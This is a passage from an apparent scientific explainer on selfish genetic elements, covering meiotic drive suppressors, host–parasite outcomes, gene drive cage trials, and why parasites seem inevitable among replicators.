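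Suppressors may also have little time to evolve, because once a killer has taken over the whole population, there is no drive left to prevent. Finally, Scott and West assume that only the strongest unsuppressed element affects a trait. If the harms of weak elements add up instead, ten elements that each reduce fitness by 0.5% would together reduce it by about 5%, though suppressing any one of them might not be worthwhile.

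### Suppressors made from drivers

The best-understood suppressor, *Nmy* (short for *Not much yang*), acts against *Dox*, the X-linked gene that gives *Drosophila simulans* males mostly daughters. According to *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, males with a broken copy of *Dox* produce normal sperm and normal numbers of sons, so the flies don't need the gene for anything else. *Nmy* descends from *Dox*. An enzyme copied RNA from *Dox* back into DNA, much as a retrotransposon copies itself, and the new DNA ended up on another chromosome.

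*Nmy* contains part of its sequence twice, in opposite directions, so its RNA folds back on itself like a hairpin. An enzyme called Dicer-2 cuts the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long, and a protein called AGO2 uses them to find and destroy RNA from *Dox*. Biologists call this RNA interference. Like the piRNA defense, it uses short RNAs to find a matching target.

Lin and Hu reported in 2018 that *D. simulans* males without Dicer-2 or AGO2 produce far more RNA from *Dox* and a related gene, and are completely sterile. Males therefore need RNA interference to reproduce, but the same enzymes process many other hairpin RNAs, so the sterility might not come from *Dox*.

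Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, deleted the hairpin genes *Nmy* and *Tmy* one at a time. In males without *Nmy*, about 90% of offspring were daughters at 18°C, and about half of the developing sperm had misshapen nuclei, mainly those with a Y chromosome. Males without *Tmy* were sterile at every temperature tested. Both problems went away in males whose X chromosome naturally lacked certain members of the *Dox* family, so the damage comes from the drivers that the hairpins normally silence.

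The experiment also shows a drawback of suppression. Males of this strain now need *Tmy* to be fertile, because the genes it silences are still in the genome and still work.

Such networks can change quickly. Presgraves and colleagues count about five *Dox*-like genes in *D. simulans* and 12 in each of its two closest relatives, all of which arose within roughly the last 250,000 years. Each species has two hairpin genes that seem to target different members of the family. *Regulatory logic of endogenous RNAi in silencing de novo genomic conflicts* reports that removing Dicer-2 strongly activated the targets of the youngest hairpins but had little effect on the targets of the oldest. This suggests that suppression matters most soon after a driver appears.

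Other suppressors have similar origins. Some ordinary maize chromosomes carry six broken copies of the kinesin gene that Ab10 needs for part of its drive. These copies produce short RNAs that may silence the working gene. In fission yeast, some *wtf* genes no longer make the poison but still make the antidote, which protects any spore that inherits them. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* describes another case in *D. melanogaster*, where repeats called *Su(Ste)* suppress related genes through piRNAs.

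A duplicated or damaged driver may thus need only a few more changes to become a suppressor, which would make suppressors more common than if each had to evolve from scratch. But suppressors don't always evolve. Researchers have searched extensively for suppressors of the mouse *t* haplotype without finding a confirmed one.

Other suppressors are hard to trace to a single gene. Lyttle (1979), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .2*, tracked the accumulation of genes that modify *Segregation Distorter* in laboratory populations by measuring the average strength of drive and how much it varied. The driver chromosomes were joined to the Y, so drive also produced an excess of sons. This probably made selection for suppression stronger than it would be against the ordinary form of the driver, which doesn't affect the sex ratio.

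### Recombination as a defense

A suppressor usually works against one driver or a few related ones. Recombination hinders any driver that needs two separate genes.

Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, proposed that recombination evolved partly because it breaks up meiotic drivers. In their model, drivers continually arise, and genes that increase recombination spread because they reduce the harm drivers do to organisms. Such a gene benefits in the same way as a suppressor, but it doesn't have to match a particular driver.

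The model shows only that drive could have favored recombination. Recombination also creates new combinations of useful alleles, and in many species the physical links it forms between paired chromosomes help them separate correctly. Either benefit could maintain recombination in a species without drivers. In *Scrambling Eggs*, Brandvain and Coop (2012) argue that drivers in female meiosis select for changes in the female recombination rate, which could help explain why the rate often differs between the sexes.

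Recombination that disrupts one cheating gene may help another, so more of it isn't always better protection. Meiosis has two divisions, and two alleles can separate at either one, depending on whether recombination has occurred between the gene and the centromere, the part of the chromosome that the cell pulls on. *Games in tetrads* (Haig, 2010) shows that a gene near the centromere can gain by acting against spores from which it separated at the first division, while a gene farther away can gain by acting against those from which it separated at the second.

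Drivers keep recombination from separating their poison and antidote by encoding both in one gene, as *wtf* drivers do, or by sitting in an inversion or on a sex chromosome. *Convergent evolution of complex genomic rearrangements in two fungal meiotic drive elements* examined two spore killers, *Sk-2* and *Sk-3*, in the mold *Neurospora intermedia*. They lie in the same part of the genome but seem to have separate origins, and each has accumulated its own inversions.

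The structure of the chromosome can also limit drive. A large centromere sometimes attaches to the cell's machinery in a way that gets its chromosome into the egg. In some species, chromosomes have no single centromere and instead attach at many points along their length. Presgraves and colleagues mention the unconfirmed hypothesis that this arrangement evolved as a defense, since no one stretch of DNA then has much influence over where the chromosome goes.

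### Mitochondria from one parent

A cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and some variants replicate faster than others. A fast variant can take over a cell even if it supplies less energy. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, such a variant could enter new family lines with every mating, as a transposon does. When only the mother passes on mitochondria, the variant stays in the line where it arose, so all the harm falls on that line. Selection against the line can then remove the variant too.

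This danger is real in baker's yeast, where both parent cells contribute mitochondria when they mate. Some mutants have lost most of their mitochondrial DNA and can't use oxygen to produce energy. When certain of these mutants mate with normal cells, nearly all the descendants end up with the defective DNA.

This doesn't establish why inheritance from one parent evolved. Mixing two types of mitochondrial DNA may be harmful even when neither is selfish. Inheritance from one parent also makes offspring from different families differ more, which helps selection remove ordinary harmful mutations. All of these benefits favor the same rule, so we can't tell from its existence alone which of them led to it.

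The rule also lets genes cheat, as when mitochondrial mutations disable a plant's pollen. Genes in the nucleus lose when pollen fails, and in many plants some have evolved to restore it, as Leigh's argument predicts. This conflict can last a long time. *ch21 Notes*, from the website of an evolution textbook, cites a study of the alpine plant *Silene acaulis* in which highly diverse mitochondrial DNA implied that variants linked to male sterility had long coexisted.

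### A single cell and a separate germline

Most animals and plants start life as one fertilized egg. This limits cells that multiply at the expense of the rest of the body. Suppose that a mutation of this kind is present in a fraction *f* of the cells that could found the next generation, and that each offspring starts from *N* of them, chosen at random. The variance between offspring in the share of mutant cells is

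*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*

With *f* = 0.1 and a single founding cell, one offspring in ten has the mutation in every cell and the others don't have it at all. The mutant offspring suffer its full effect, so selection can easily remove them. With 100 founding cells, nearly every offspring has between 4% and 16% mutant cells. The offspring differ much less, so selection between them is much weaker, and the mutant cells could keep increasing within each body.

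Social amoebas form a multicellular body from many separate cells instead of growing it from one. When food runs out, thousands of them gather into a stalk topped with spores, and the stalk cells die. If the cells are not closely related, strains that put more than their share of cells into the spores can spread. This supports the view that starting from a single cell keeps such cheating in check. But sexual reproduction already requires a single-cell stage, because one egg joins with one sperm, so that stage may have evolved for sex and limited cheating only as a side effect.

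Many animals also set the germline aside early in development. A mutation that later arises in the skin or gut can make its cells multiply, but it can't reach the next generation. The biologist Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that early separation evolved to keep such cells out of the germline. However, plants and some simple animals, such as sponges, form eggs and sperm from cells that also contribute to the body, and they have persisted for hundreds of millions of years. Plants may have less need for early separation because their cells have rigid walls and can't move through the body. Early separation may also protect the germline from ordinary mutations by reducing the number of times its cells divide.

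Neither arrangement does much against transposons and drivers. An element already present in the fertilized egg is in every cell of the body, including the germline. In flies, the P element moves only in the germline, because other cells leave an intron in its RNA and can't make working transposase. New copies arise where offspring can inherit them, and the rest of the fly's body escapes most of the damage. Some fly retrotransposons can get past the separation between body and germline by becoming active in the cells around a developing egg and entering the egg as virus-like particles. A few cancers avoid the single-cell stage by spreading directly from one animal to another, as in dogs and Tasmanian devils.

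### Silencing DNA that has no partner

*Neurospora* silences unpaired DNA during meiosis. This could stop drivers as well as transposons, because a new driver gene is often present on only one chromosome of a pair.

The mechanism looks like a defense because it uses the same kinds of proteins as RNA interference and also silences matching copies that do have a partner. Silencing those paired copies would make little sense if the system only checked whether chromosomes had lined up properly. But it also silences useful genes. If one parent lacks a gene needed to form spores, the mold silences the other parent's copy, and the cross can fail. Turning the system off makes some crosses between related species more fertile, so it may also help keep species apart, whether or not selection favored it for that reason.

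The spore killers *Sk-2* and *Sk-3* weaken this silencing. Their inversions and extra genes leave parts of their chromosomes without a proper partner, so full silencing might shut down the genes the killers need.

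## Who wins in the long run, the host or the selfish element?

A driver can weaken a defense, as *Sk-2* and *Sk-3* do, and the host can then evolve a new one. These contests can have at least five outcomes: the host suppresses the element, the element spreads to every individual, the two coexist for a very long time, the host evolves a use for the element, or the host population dies out.

### Suppression

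One of the clearest examples is *Paris*, a driver on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe how it spread from southeast Africa to the Indian Ocean and Egypt over about two decades. Populations became strongly female-biased when it arrived. Suppressors on the Y and other chromosomes followed only a few years later, and the sex ratio returned to normal wherever they spread.

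Suppressors can also keep a driver rare without eliminating it. *Segregation Distorter* is uncommon in wild *D. melanogaster*, either because flies have lost the *Responder* repeats it targets or because genes elsewhere suppress it. Chang, Handler and Fuda (2025) separated the two effects in a natural population and found that widespread suppressors were a major reason the driver was rare (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*).

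When suppression is complete, nothing about the host reveals the driver. *Overdrive* is fully suppressed in the subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura* where it occurs. Researchers discovered it was a driver only by crossing this subspecies with another. The hybrid sons were almost sterile, but they produced a little working sperm as they aged, and most of their offspring were daughters.

### Spread to every individual

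The effect of a driver that reaches every individual also becomes invisible, because no eggs, sperm or spores without it remain. Presgraves and colleagues report that *Spok2*, a spore killer in the fungus *Podospora anserina*, was likely once present in the whole species, but that about 13% of strains now have a deletion in its place.

Selection no longer favors the driving ability of such a gene, so mutations gradually destroy that ability. In a driver with a poison and an antidote, the poison should usually decay first, because losing it does no harm, while a spore that loses the antidote can die if others still make the poison.

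Some drivers last longer because they can move. *Spok3* and *Spok4*, two relatives of *Spok2*, sit inside a giant transposon called *Enterprise*, which has carried them to at least four places in the *P. anserina* genome. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that moving to a new site lets a driver start spreading again after it has taken over at the old one. The *wtf* drivers, which also spread to new sites, have existed in fission yeasts for over 100 million years.

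### Long coexistence

Some drivers neither take over nor disappear. The best-studied is SR, an X chromosome in *D. pseudoobscura* that is more than a million years old. Males with SR father only daughters. About 30% of X chromosomes are SR near the US-Mexico border, and the share falls to zero in Canada. This pattern has hardly changed since researchers first mapped it in the 1930s.

Two things seem to stop SR from taking over. First, females that inherit it from both parents have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. Second, females mate with several males (polyandry), and SR males do badly when their sperm have to compete because they produce only about half as many sperm as normal males.

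A simple model shows how the two combine. Let *s* be the fraction by which two copies of SR reduce a female's offspring, and let *w* be the number of offspring an SR male fathers, relative to a normal male. In a large, randomly mating population, SR should settle at a frequency of

(2*w* − 1)/(4*sw*)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. If *s* is 0.5 and SR males are as successful as others (*w* = 1), SR settles at 50%. Now suppose that every female mates with two males and each sperm has an equal chance. A rare SR male then fathers a third of the offspring instead of half, so *w* is about 2/3 and SR settles at 25%. If *w* falls to 1/2, SR disappears, because having only daughters no longer makes up for having half as many offspring.

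Polyandry can't produce a stable mixture in this model without the harm to females. If *s* is 0, SR takes over when *w* is above 1/2 and disappears when *w* is below it. In the more detailed models reviewed by Price and colleagues, SR likewise stabilizes only if it has some additional disadvantage.

The pattern in wild flies fits this explanation. *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* (Price, Bretman and colleagues, 2014) reports that females mate more often in the north, where SR is rare, and that the difference is partly inherited. SR can also change mating behavior. In an experiment described in *Selfish genetic elements promote polyandry in a fly* (Price, Lewis and colleagues, 2008), females that risked mating with SR males evolved to remate more often. But nobody knows why polyandry is more common in the north, so another regional difference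 could contribute to the pattern.

Polyandry may also explain why the *t* haplotype is so much rarer in wild mice than simple models predict. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* reports that 11.8% of 3,126 newborns in one population carried it, whereas a model in which each female mates with one male predicted 66%. In laboratory tests, carrier males fathered only about 11% of the offspring when they competed with normal males. With that success rate, the model predicts that the *t* haplotype will die out if more than 58% of females mate with several males. The estimate for this population was 61%, too close to the threshold to be conclusive, but the *t* haplotype had been declining there since 2002.

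It is harder to explain why *D. pseudoobscura* has no known suppressors of SR. Price and colleagues consider five possibilities:

- **Researchers have missed them.** This is unlikely after large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s.
- **SR does too little harm.** The damage to females and to the sex ratio suggests otherwise.
- **The species is bad at evolving suppressors.** But one of its subspecies completely suppresses *Overdrive*.
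- **The right mutation hasn't happened yet.** SR is very old and the fly is abundant, so there has been plenty of time for one.
- **SR has become very hard to suppress.** Its inversions hold together more than 2,100 genes, which may include many that evolved to defeat earlier suppressors.

Price and colleagues find the last explanation the most promising but point out a problem. If the earlier suppressors are gone, the genes that overcame them no longer have a function, so those genes should decay, or simpler versions of SR should replace the complicated one.

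Transposons can also coexist with their hosts for a long time if they insert where they do little harm. Werren calls such places "safe havens". The insect retrotransposons R1 and R2 insert only into the genes for ribosomal RNA. A genome has many copies of these genes and keeps producing new ones, so losing a few does little harm.

### Co-option

The host sometimes takes over part of a selfish element for its own use, which biologists call co-option. Vertebrates make many different antibodies by cutting and rejoining gene segments in developing immune cells. The enzyme that makes the cuts probably descends from a transposase. It recognizes short sequences at the ends of a stretch of DNA and cuts the stretch out, much as a transposase cuts out a transposon, but the cell normally discards this DNA instead of inserting it elsewhere.

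The placenta relies on proteins called syncytins, which came from retroviruses that had inserted themselves into the germline. The viruses used these proteins to fuse with cells, and the placenta uses them to fuse its own cells into a continuous layer between the mother's blood and the fetus. Mouse embryos that lack one of the syncytin genes die before birth. Different groups of mammals co-opted such genes from different viruses.

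In these cases, the useful part no longer copies itself, so the element hasn't survived as a selfish one. By contrast, the retrotransposons at the ends of fruit fly chromosomes still multiply, but in a place where the fly needs them to. Chromosomes tend to get shorter each time a cell copies them, and these elements make up for the loss by adding new copies of themselves to the ends.

A host can also come to depend on an element without gaining anything from it. Werren warns that this dependence can look like cooperation. If a host has evolved to compensate for an element's effects, removing the element may harm the host, even though the host would have been better off never acquiring it.

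### Collapse

Hamilton's calculation showed that a driver on a sex chromosome could eliminate a population. Price, Hurst and Wedell (2010), in *Polyandry prevents extinction*, tested this with SR in laboratory populations of *D. pseudoobscura*. They let females in some populations mate with several males, as they do in the wild, and limited females in 12 others to one mate each.

Five of those 12 populations died out within 15 generations because they ran out of males, according to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*. At least one died out within nine. None of the populations with multiple mating died out, and SR was much less common in them.

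The experiment shows that a natural driver can destroy a population quickly when females mate only once. It didn't measure how often this happens in the wild, where flies can arrive from elsewhere and females usually mate several times.

Reports of selfish elements causing wild populations to collapse are very rare. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* mentions one case in Washington State, where a driving X chromosome left a population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* with only females, and the population crashed.

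There is indirect evidence from stalk-eyed flies that small populations with a driver may die out before they evolve a suppressor. *Male eyespan size is associated with meiotic drive in wild stalk-eyed flies* found no drive-associated alleles at half of the sites sampled in one river valley. These alleles were missing from small populations and more common in dense ones. However, a driver can also disappear from a small population by chance, which would produce the same pattern.

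A very uneven sex ratio doesn't always make a population collapse. *Persistence of an extreme sex-ratio bias in a natural population* (Dyson and Hurst, 2004) uses records from the early 20th century to describe a butterfly population that had remained strongly biased for decades.

### The missing extinctions

Collapses would be easy to overlook even if they were common. In the driving Y example, the last females disappeared within 15 generations, which is only a few years for a fly with several generations a year. No flies would then be left to test, and migrants without the driver might soon recolonize the area.

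Researchers can study only the populations that lasted, which creates a survivorship bias. Suppose a driver enters 100 isolated fly populations, of which 60 die out and 40 evolve suppressors. If flies from the 40 then resettle the empty places, a later survey will find suppressors in every population. The host will appear to win every time, even though it lost in 60 of the 100 original populations.

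The same bias could affect which drivers we see. In the models from *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, complete drive on the X caused rapid extinction, while populations with weaker drive could survive. Weak drivers may therefore be common partly because many hosts of strong ones have gone extinct. But strong drivers are easier to notice, so we can't easily work out the true proportion of weak to strong drivers from known cases.

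### Escalation

A mutation can reactivate a suppressed element, as happened when L1 lost the sequence that a zinc-finger protein recognized. Drivers can also increase their number of copies or evolve additional ways to spread. Keais, Saad-Roy and Gonzalez-Sqalli (2025), in *A selfish supergene causes meiotic drive through both sexes in Drosophila*, describe an X chromosome in *Drosophila testacea* that distorts inheritance in both males and females.

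Most known host responses involve recognizing a new target, for example with new piRNAs. In *Escalation of genome defense capacity enables control of an expanding meiotic driver*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that *D. melanogaster* had instead evolved to make more of the proteins that do the silencing.

The driver is *Stellate*, a family of genes on the X chromosome. Laboratory strains have either about 20 or about 200 copies. If the fly doesn't silence them, a male with few copies has mostly daughters and a male with many is sterile. The *Su(Ste)* repeats on the Y chromosome produce piRNAs that the proteins Aubergine and AGO3 use to find and cut *Stellate* RNA. But the testes can contain at least ten times as much *Stellate* RNA as transposon RNA, so matching piRNAs may not be enough if there are too few of these proteins to use them.

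Chen and colleagues tested 92 related genes and found one, which they named *Trailblazer*, that the flies need in order to silence *Stellate*. Its protein increases the production of two silencing proteins, Aubergine and AGO3. Males without *Trailblazer* were sterile if they had about 200 copies of *Stellate*, but not if they had about 20. Supplying more of either silencing protein or reducing *Stellate* restored their fertility.

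The researchers then replaced *Trailblazer* with the version from *D. simulans*, a species without *Stellate*, and the flies could no longer silence the driver properly. Replacing only the part of the protein that binds DNA had the same effect, so changes in that part gave *Trailblazer* its new role. The evidence that selection favored these changes is weaker (*P* = 0.047), and the experiments can't show whether *Stellate* had already multiplied when the changes occurred.

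The new defense may not have ended the conflict. Larracuente and colleagues describe recent evidence that *Stellate*, which long seemed to be a fully suppressed relic, probably still drives in natural populations. Silencing it may also use up proteins that the fly needs against transposons. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that a host with limited silencing capacity could lose some control over one selfish element as it gains control of another.

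### A test with engineered drivers

Researchers are building selfish elements, called gene drives, to reduce populations of mosquitoes and other pests, or to stop them from spreading disease. Many of these drives work like VDE, the homing gene in yeast, but use the enzyme Cas9 and a guide RNA to cut a site that the researchers choose. Researchers can use these drives to test whether a driver that harms its host provokes resistance, as the theory predicts.

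Hosts often evolve resistance to gene drives. Price and colleagues cite work in which resistance appeared within a single generation. It usually arises when a repair changes the target site without copying the drive, as can also happen with natural homing genes. If the target gene still works after this change, carriers of the resistant version escape the harm and it spreads.

In cage trials with the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, the drive's target affected whether resistance took hold. In a trial published in 2017, a drive that disrupted a female fertility gene spread at first, but resistant versions of the gene then replaced it. A 2018 trial targeted a part of the gene *doublesex* that hardly varies and that females need to develop normally. Most changes to this site leave females sterile, even if they prevent the drive from cutting it, so these changes gain no advantage. The drive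 spread through both cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed without resistance taking hold.

Resistance spread when a mutation could restore fertility and didn't when such mutations were rare or absent, which supports the prediction. But cages are too small to rule out rare mutations. Suppose a working resistant version arises in one of every million chromosomes exposed to the drive. A cage of 600 mosquitoes exposes at most 12,000 chromosomes in ten generations, so the chance of seeing it is only about 1%. In a wild population of ten million, it would almost certainly appear.

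A carefully chosen target protects a drive only against resistance at that site, and wild mosquitoes could still evolve suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Presgraves and colleagues expect this if a released drive harms its carriers, and they point out that short RNAs could silence a drive whatever site it targets.

### How much of the genome does this conflict explain?

Biologists widely accept that selfish copying explains why genomes contain so many transposons. The role of meiotic drive is more controversial. Presgraves and colleagues argue that meiotic drive has also shaped chromosomes, including features that neither a benefit to the organism nor chance seems to explain well.

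The centromere, where the cell pulls on the chromosome, may be the strongest example of a continuing conflict. Its DNA and some of the proteins that bind to it evolve unusually fast, even though it does the same job in every species. Competition to enter the egg could explain this. In mice, larger centromeres attract more of these proteins and tend to face the egg side of the dividing cell. A centromere that grows can therefore gain an advantage, and selection may then favor proteins that reduce that advantage.

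Drive could also change the number of chromosomes. In humans and chickens, two chromosomes that have fused at their centromeres reach the egg more than half the time, while in some laboratory mice the unfused ones reach it more often. Over many generations, this bias could leave a species with mostly fused or mostly unfused chromosomes. Many mammals and fish do have mostly one type.

The main alternative is that selection is often too weak to remove slightly harmful DNA. Chance largely determines the fate of a mutation if its harm is much less than 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size. If *N* is 10,000, this threshold is 0.005%, so an insertion that reduces the number of offspring by 0.001% can spread by chance. If *N* is a million, selection will usually remove the same insertion. Michael Lynch and John Conery used this argument in 2003 to explain why organisms with small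 populations tend to have larger genomes.

Weak selection and selfish copying can work together, since copying adds DNA and weak selection allows it to stay. But weak selection doesn't easily explain why a protein would change faster than chance alone allows, as some centromere proteins seem to do. The evidence is more ambiguous for the Y chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues doubt that weak selection alone explains its rapid changes, and suggest that Y chromosomes often escape drivers on the X by losing the repeats those drivers target. A Y that escaped this way would spread and reduce genetic variety, but the lack of recombination on the Y also reduces variety, even without drive.

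Other biologists think much repeated DNA persists because it is useful. Transposon fragments occur in about a quarter of human promoters, the regions where cells start reading genes, and some of them help control those genes. However, Werren cautions against inferring a function from location alone. A deletion near a gene can easily damage the gene, so fragments there may last longer even if they do nothing. Biologists who favor usefulness also have to explain why the pufferfish manages with transposons in only about 3% of its genome.

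Transposons can persist simply because they copy themselves. This is a simpler explanation than the related idea that they persist because the mutations they cause help populations adapt. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates most transposons from any useful mutation they cause elsewhere in the genome, so they gain little from it, even if some of these mutations later prove valuable to the population.

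At least one prediction about drive has experimental support. In 1992, the biologist Laurence Hurst predicted from the structure and silencing of *Stellate* that it was an old driver, and experiments have since confirmed that it can distort the sex ratio. Much of the larger argument for drive is still untested. Presgraves and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has confirmed that drive plays an important role in the inversions that distinguish species, and that the evidence for its effect on chromosome number is weaker in flies than in mammals. Past drive is also hard to rule out, because a driver that took over long ago may have left only broken sequences. The team therefore proposes searching genomes for several signs of drive at once, such as rapid evolution, extra gene copies and matching short RNAs, and then testing the candidates in crosses.

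## Do parasites arise in copying systems other than genomes?

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* that parasites will emerge in any simple system of evolving replicators, whatever it consists of. Almost no organism is free of selfish elements. The only apparent exceptions they mention are some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have lost many of their genes.

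Selfish DNA may be one case of a much more general problem. Researchers have looked for other cases in test tubes and computers, where they know exactly what was present at the start.

### Why parasites might be inevitable

Koonin and colleagues imagine a molecule with two parts. One part encodes a replicase, an enzyme that copies such molecules. The other is a recognition signal that the replicase must find before it can start copying.

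Suppose an error deletes part of the replicase gene but leaves the signal intact. The shortened molecule can't make the enzyme, but enzymes from intact molecules still copy it. It is now a parasite of the intact molecules, much as Alu is a parasite of L1. It also has an advantage over them, because a shorter molecule takes less time and material to copy.

A replicase could avoid copying parasites by checking the whole sequence instead of a short signal. But while there are no parasites, this extra checking is only a disadvantage, so molecules whose replicase checks less would replace those whose replicase checks more. Parasites could then spread.

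The argument also has a mathematical version. Suppose that a parasite copies *q* times as fast as its host. A defense of strength *e* divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's by 1 + *αe*, where *α* measures the relative cost of the defense. If hosts and parasites decay at the same rate and the number of hosts is steady, a rare parasite's reproduction number is

R = *q*(1 + *αe*)/(1 + *e*)

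The cost of the defense helps the parasite because it reduces the number of hosts, which leaves more resources unused.

A parasite that has lost 80% of its length copies about five times as fast as its host. If *α* is 0.01, the defense stops this parasite once *e* exceeds about 4.2, and it slows the host's copying by only 4%. If *α* is 0.1, *e* has to exceed 8, and the defense slows the host's copying by 44%. If *α* is 0.2 or more, no defense can stop the parasite.

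A defense that slows copying only slightly can therefore keep parasites out, but Koonin and colleagues argue that this protection won't last. Once the parasites are gone, hosts without the defense copy themselves slightly faster and take over, leaving the population vulnerable again. "Inevitable" here means that a population can't stay free of parasites forever, not that parasites are present at every moment or always win.

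### Why bacteria don't shut parasites out

Hickey argued that selfish DNA depends on sex to reach new hosts. Bacteria divide without sex, so they might seem able to escape parasites by refusing foreign DNA.

Consider an element with one copy per cell. It reduces its host's growth by a fraction *s* and disappears from a fraction *v* of cells in each generation. If each carrier passes the element to an average of *h* other cells per generation, then roughly

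R = 1 + *h* − *v* − *s*

If *s* is 0.1% and *v* is 0.01%, the element persists if every 10,000 carriers infect at least 11 new cells per generation, and dies out if they infect fewer.

In *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites*, Iranzo, Puigbò and colleagues (2016) derived the threshold for parasites to survive in a model where elements can also duplicate within a genome. They then estimated the actual rates for transposons, viruses and other mobile DNA in many groups of bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, and found that most were compatible with the long-term survival of parasites.

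Bacteria can't easily lower *h*, because they need some gene exchange themselves. In a purely clonal population, cells can't replace a damaged gene with an intact one from another cell, so harmful mutations build up. Whenever the least damaged line dies out by chance, the population can't get it back. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet* (Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin, 2013) describes a model in which gene exchange can stop the ratchet, even when the DNA comes from dead cells and carries more harmful mutations on average. In the calculations by Iranzo and colleagues, microbial populations couldn't both get rid of parasites and escape the ratchet.

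This part of the argument assumes that useful genes and parasites arrive together. A cell that could accept the genes and reject the parasites with little harm to itself would escape the problem. Bacteria have many defenses that destroy foreign DNA, but according to *Microbial defenses against mobile genetic elements and viruses*, these can use a lot of energy, interfere with other processes in the cell, or attack the cell's own DNA and kill it. Koonin and colleagues add that bacteria lose defense genes significantly more often than other genes, which suggests that the defenses often do more harm than good.

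### Objections to the argument

The journal published the reviewers' reports along with the paper by Koonin and colleagues. One reviewer, Erik van Nimwegen, agreed that parasite-free populations are hard to maintain but objected to two parts of the argument.

He thought the paper came too close to claiming a mathematical proof, since nobody can list every possible replicator. For example, some replicators might be perfectly defended while living alongside mutants with weaker defenses. The mutants would sustain the parasites, which would keep the defense worthwhile. Koonin and colleagues replied that they hadn't claimed a proof and that there was no evidence that such a complicated system was plausible.

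Van Nimwegen also objected to the physical argument made by Koonin and colleagues, which was that any defense must use energy because erasing information always takes some minimum amount. He answered that replicators use energy constantly and that evolution has no general tendency to save it. The bacterium *E. coli* makes a copying error in only about one of every 1,000 copies of its genome, so accuracy can't take very much energy. Koonin and colleagues kept the physical argument but changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places, including the title.

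The argument probably doesn't need the physics. The minimum energy required is tiny, probably too small for selection to act on, but mutations would still gradually disable a defense that had no current use. Selection can maintain the defense if new parasites appear often compared with how long this takes.

### Shrinking RNA

In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from the virus Qβ into a test tube with its replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After some copying, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube and repeated the process. They gradually shortened the time between transfers, which favored RNA that copied quickly. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length.

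*Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* describes this as "survival of the shortest". Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, cites the experiments as evidence that such evolution can reduce a replicator to little more than its recognition signals.

But Spiegelman's team supplied new replicase with every transfer, so the RNA didn't have to encode it. The short molecules therefore couldn't destroy their source of replicase, which a parasite might do. The experiment showed that replicators quickly lose information that doesn't help them get copied, but it didn't show what happens when copying depends on the lost information.

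In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) put an RNA that encodes its own replicase into tiny water droplets in oil, along with the ingredients for making proteins. After each round of copying, they added fresh droplets and mixed them with the old ones, which moved RNA between droplets.

*Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports an experiment that started with only a host RNA and ran for 120 rounds. Parasitic RNAs arose through copying errors, the first soon after copying began. The host RNA later split into two distinct lineages, and new hosts and parasites kept evolving in response to one another.

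The parasites in these experiments are short RNAs without the replicase gene, but full-length RNAs can also benefit from replicase they didn't make. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* cites an earlier experiment in which random mutations had left about 60% of the host RNAs unable to produce a working replicase. These full-length RNAs depended on replicase from the other 40%, so counting only short RNAs would miss most of the molecules that weren't contributing.

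### How compartments protect the hosts

In the model by Koonin and colleagues, parasites in a well-mixed population copy themselves until the hosts die out. The parasites then disappear too, because nothing is left to make the replicase. Compartments can prevent this by limiting which hosts a parasite can exploit.

Suppose that molecules enter droplets at random, with an average of *m* per droplet, and that a fraction *f* of them are parasites. The chance that a given host molecule has no parasite in its droplet is

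e^(−*mf*)

If one molecule in ten is a parasite, the chance that a droplet contains no parasites is 90% with an average of one molecule per droplet, 37% with ten and less than 1% with 50. Hosts can multiply freely in a droplet without parasites, but a parasite can't multiply unless it shares its droplet with a host.

The compartments don't have to be permanent. In 2016, Shigeyoshi Matsumura and colleagues repeatedly divided RNA among droplets, let it replicate, selected the droplets with working RNA, and mixed their contents. They supplied the replicase, so RNA counted as working if it could carry out a particular chemical reaction. Parasites were shorter mutants that had lost this ability but were copied faster. Repeated division and selection kept the parasites from taking over but didn't eliminate them.

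*Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* presents Matsumura's experiment as the first experimental illustration of an older theory, the stochastic corrector model. In that theory, compartments grow and divide, and some of the new ones get fewer parasites by chance. Those compartments do better, so selection between compartments counteracts the parasites' advantage within each one. The researchers did the selecting in Matsumura's experiment, so it shows that selection between compartments can work but not that it would occur in nature.

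Compartments without selection or renewal may only delay the spread of parasites. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* explains that a compartmentalized system must also remove the parasites that arise inside it. One way is to wash out part of the population periodically and mix the rest.

Under some conditions, parasites disappear entirely. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulated simple cells containing several kinds of essential genes. The researchers turned 25% of the gene copies into parasites that copied 50% faster than the useful genes. The parasites' share began to fall in the second generation, and they had almost vanished after about 16 generations. Long-term coexistence didn't occur under any of the conditions tested. This is strong evidence that parasites need not persist once they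 arise, though it doesn't show that new ones would stop arising.

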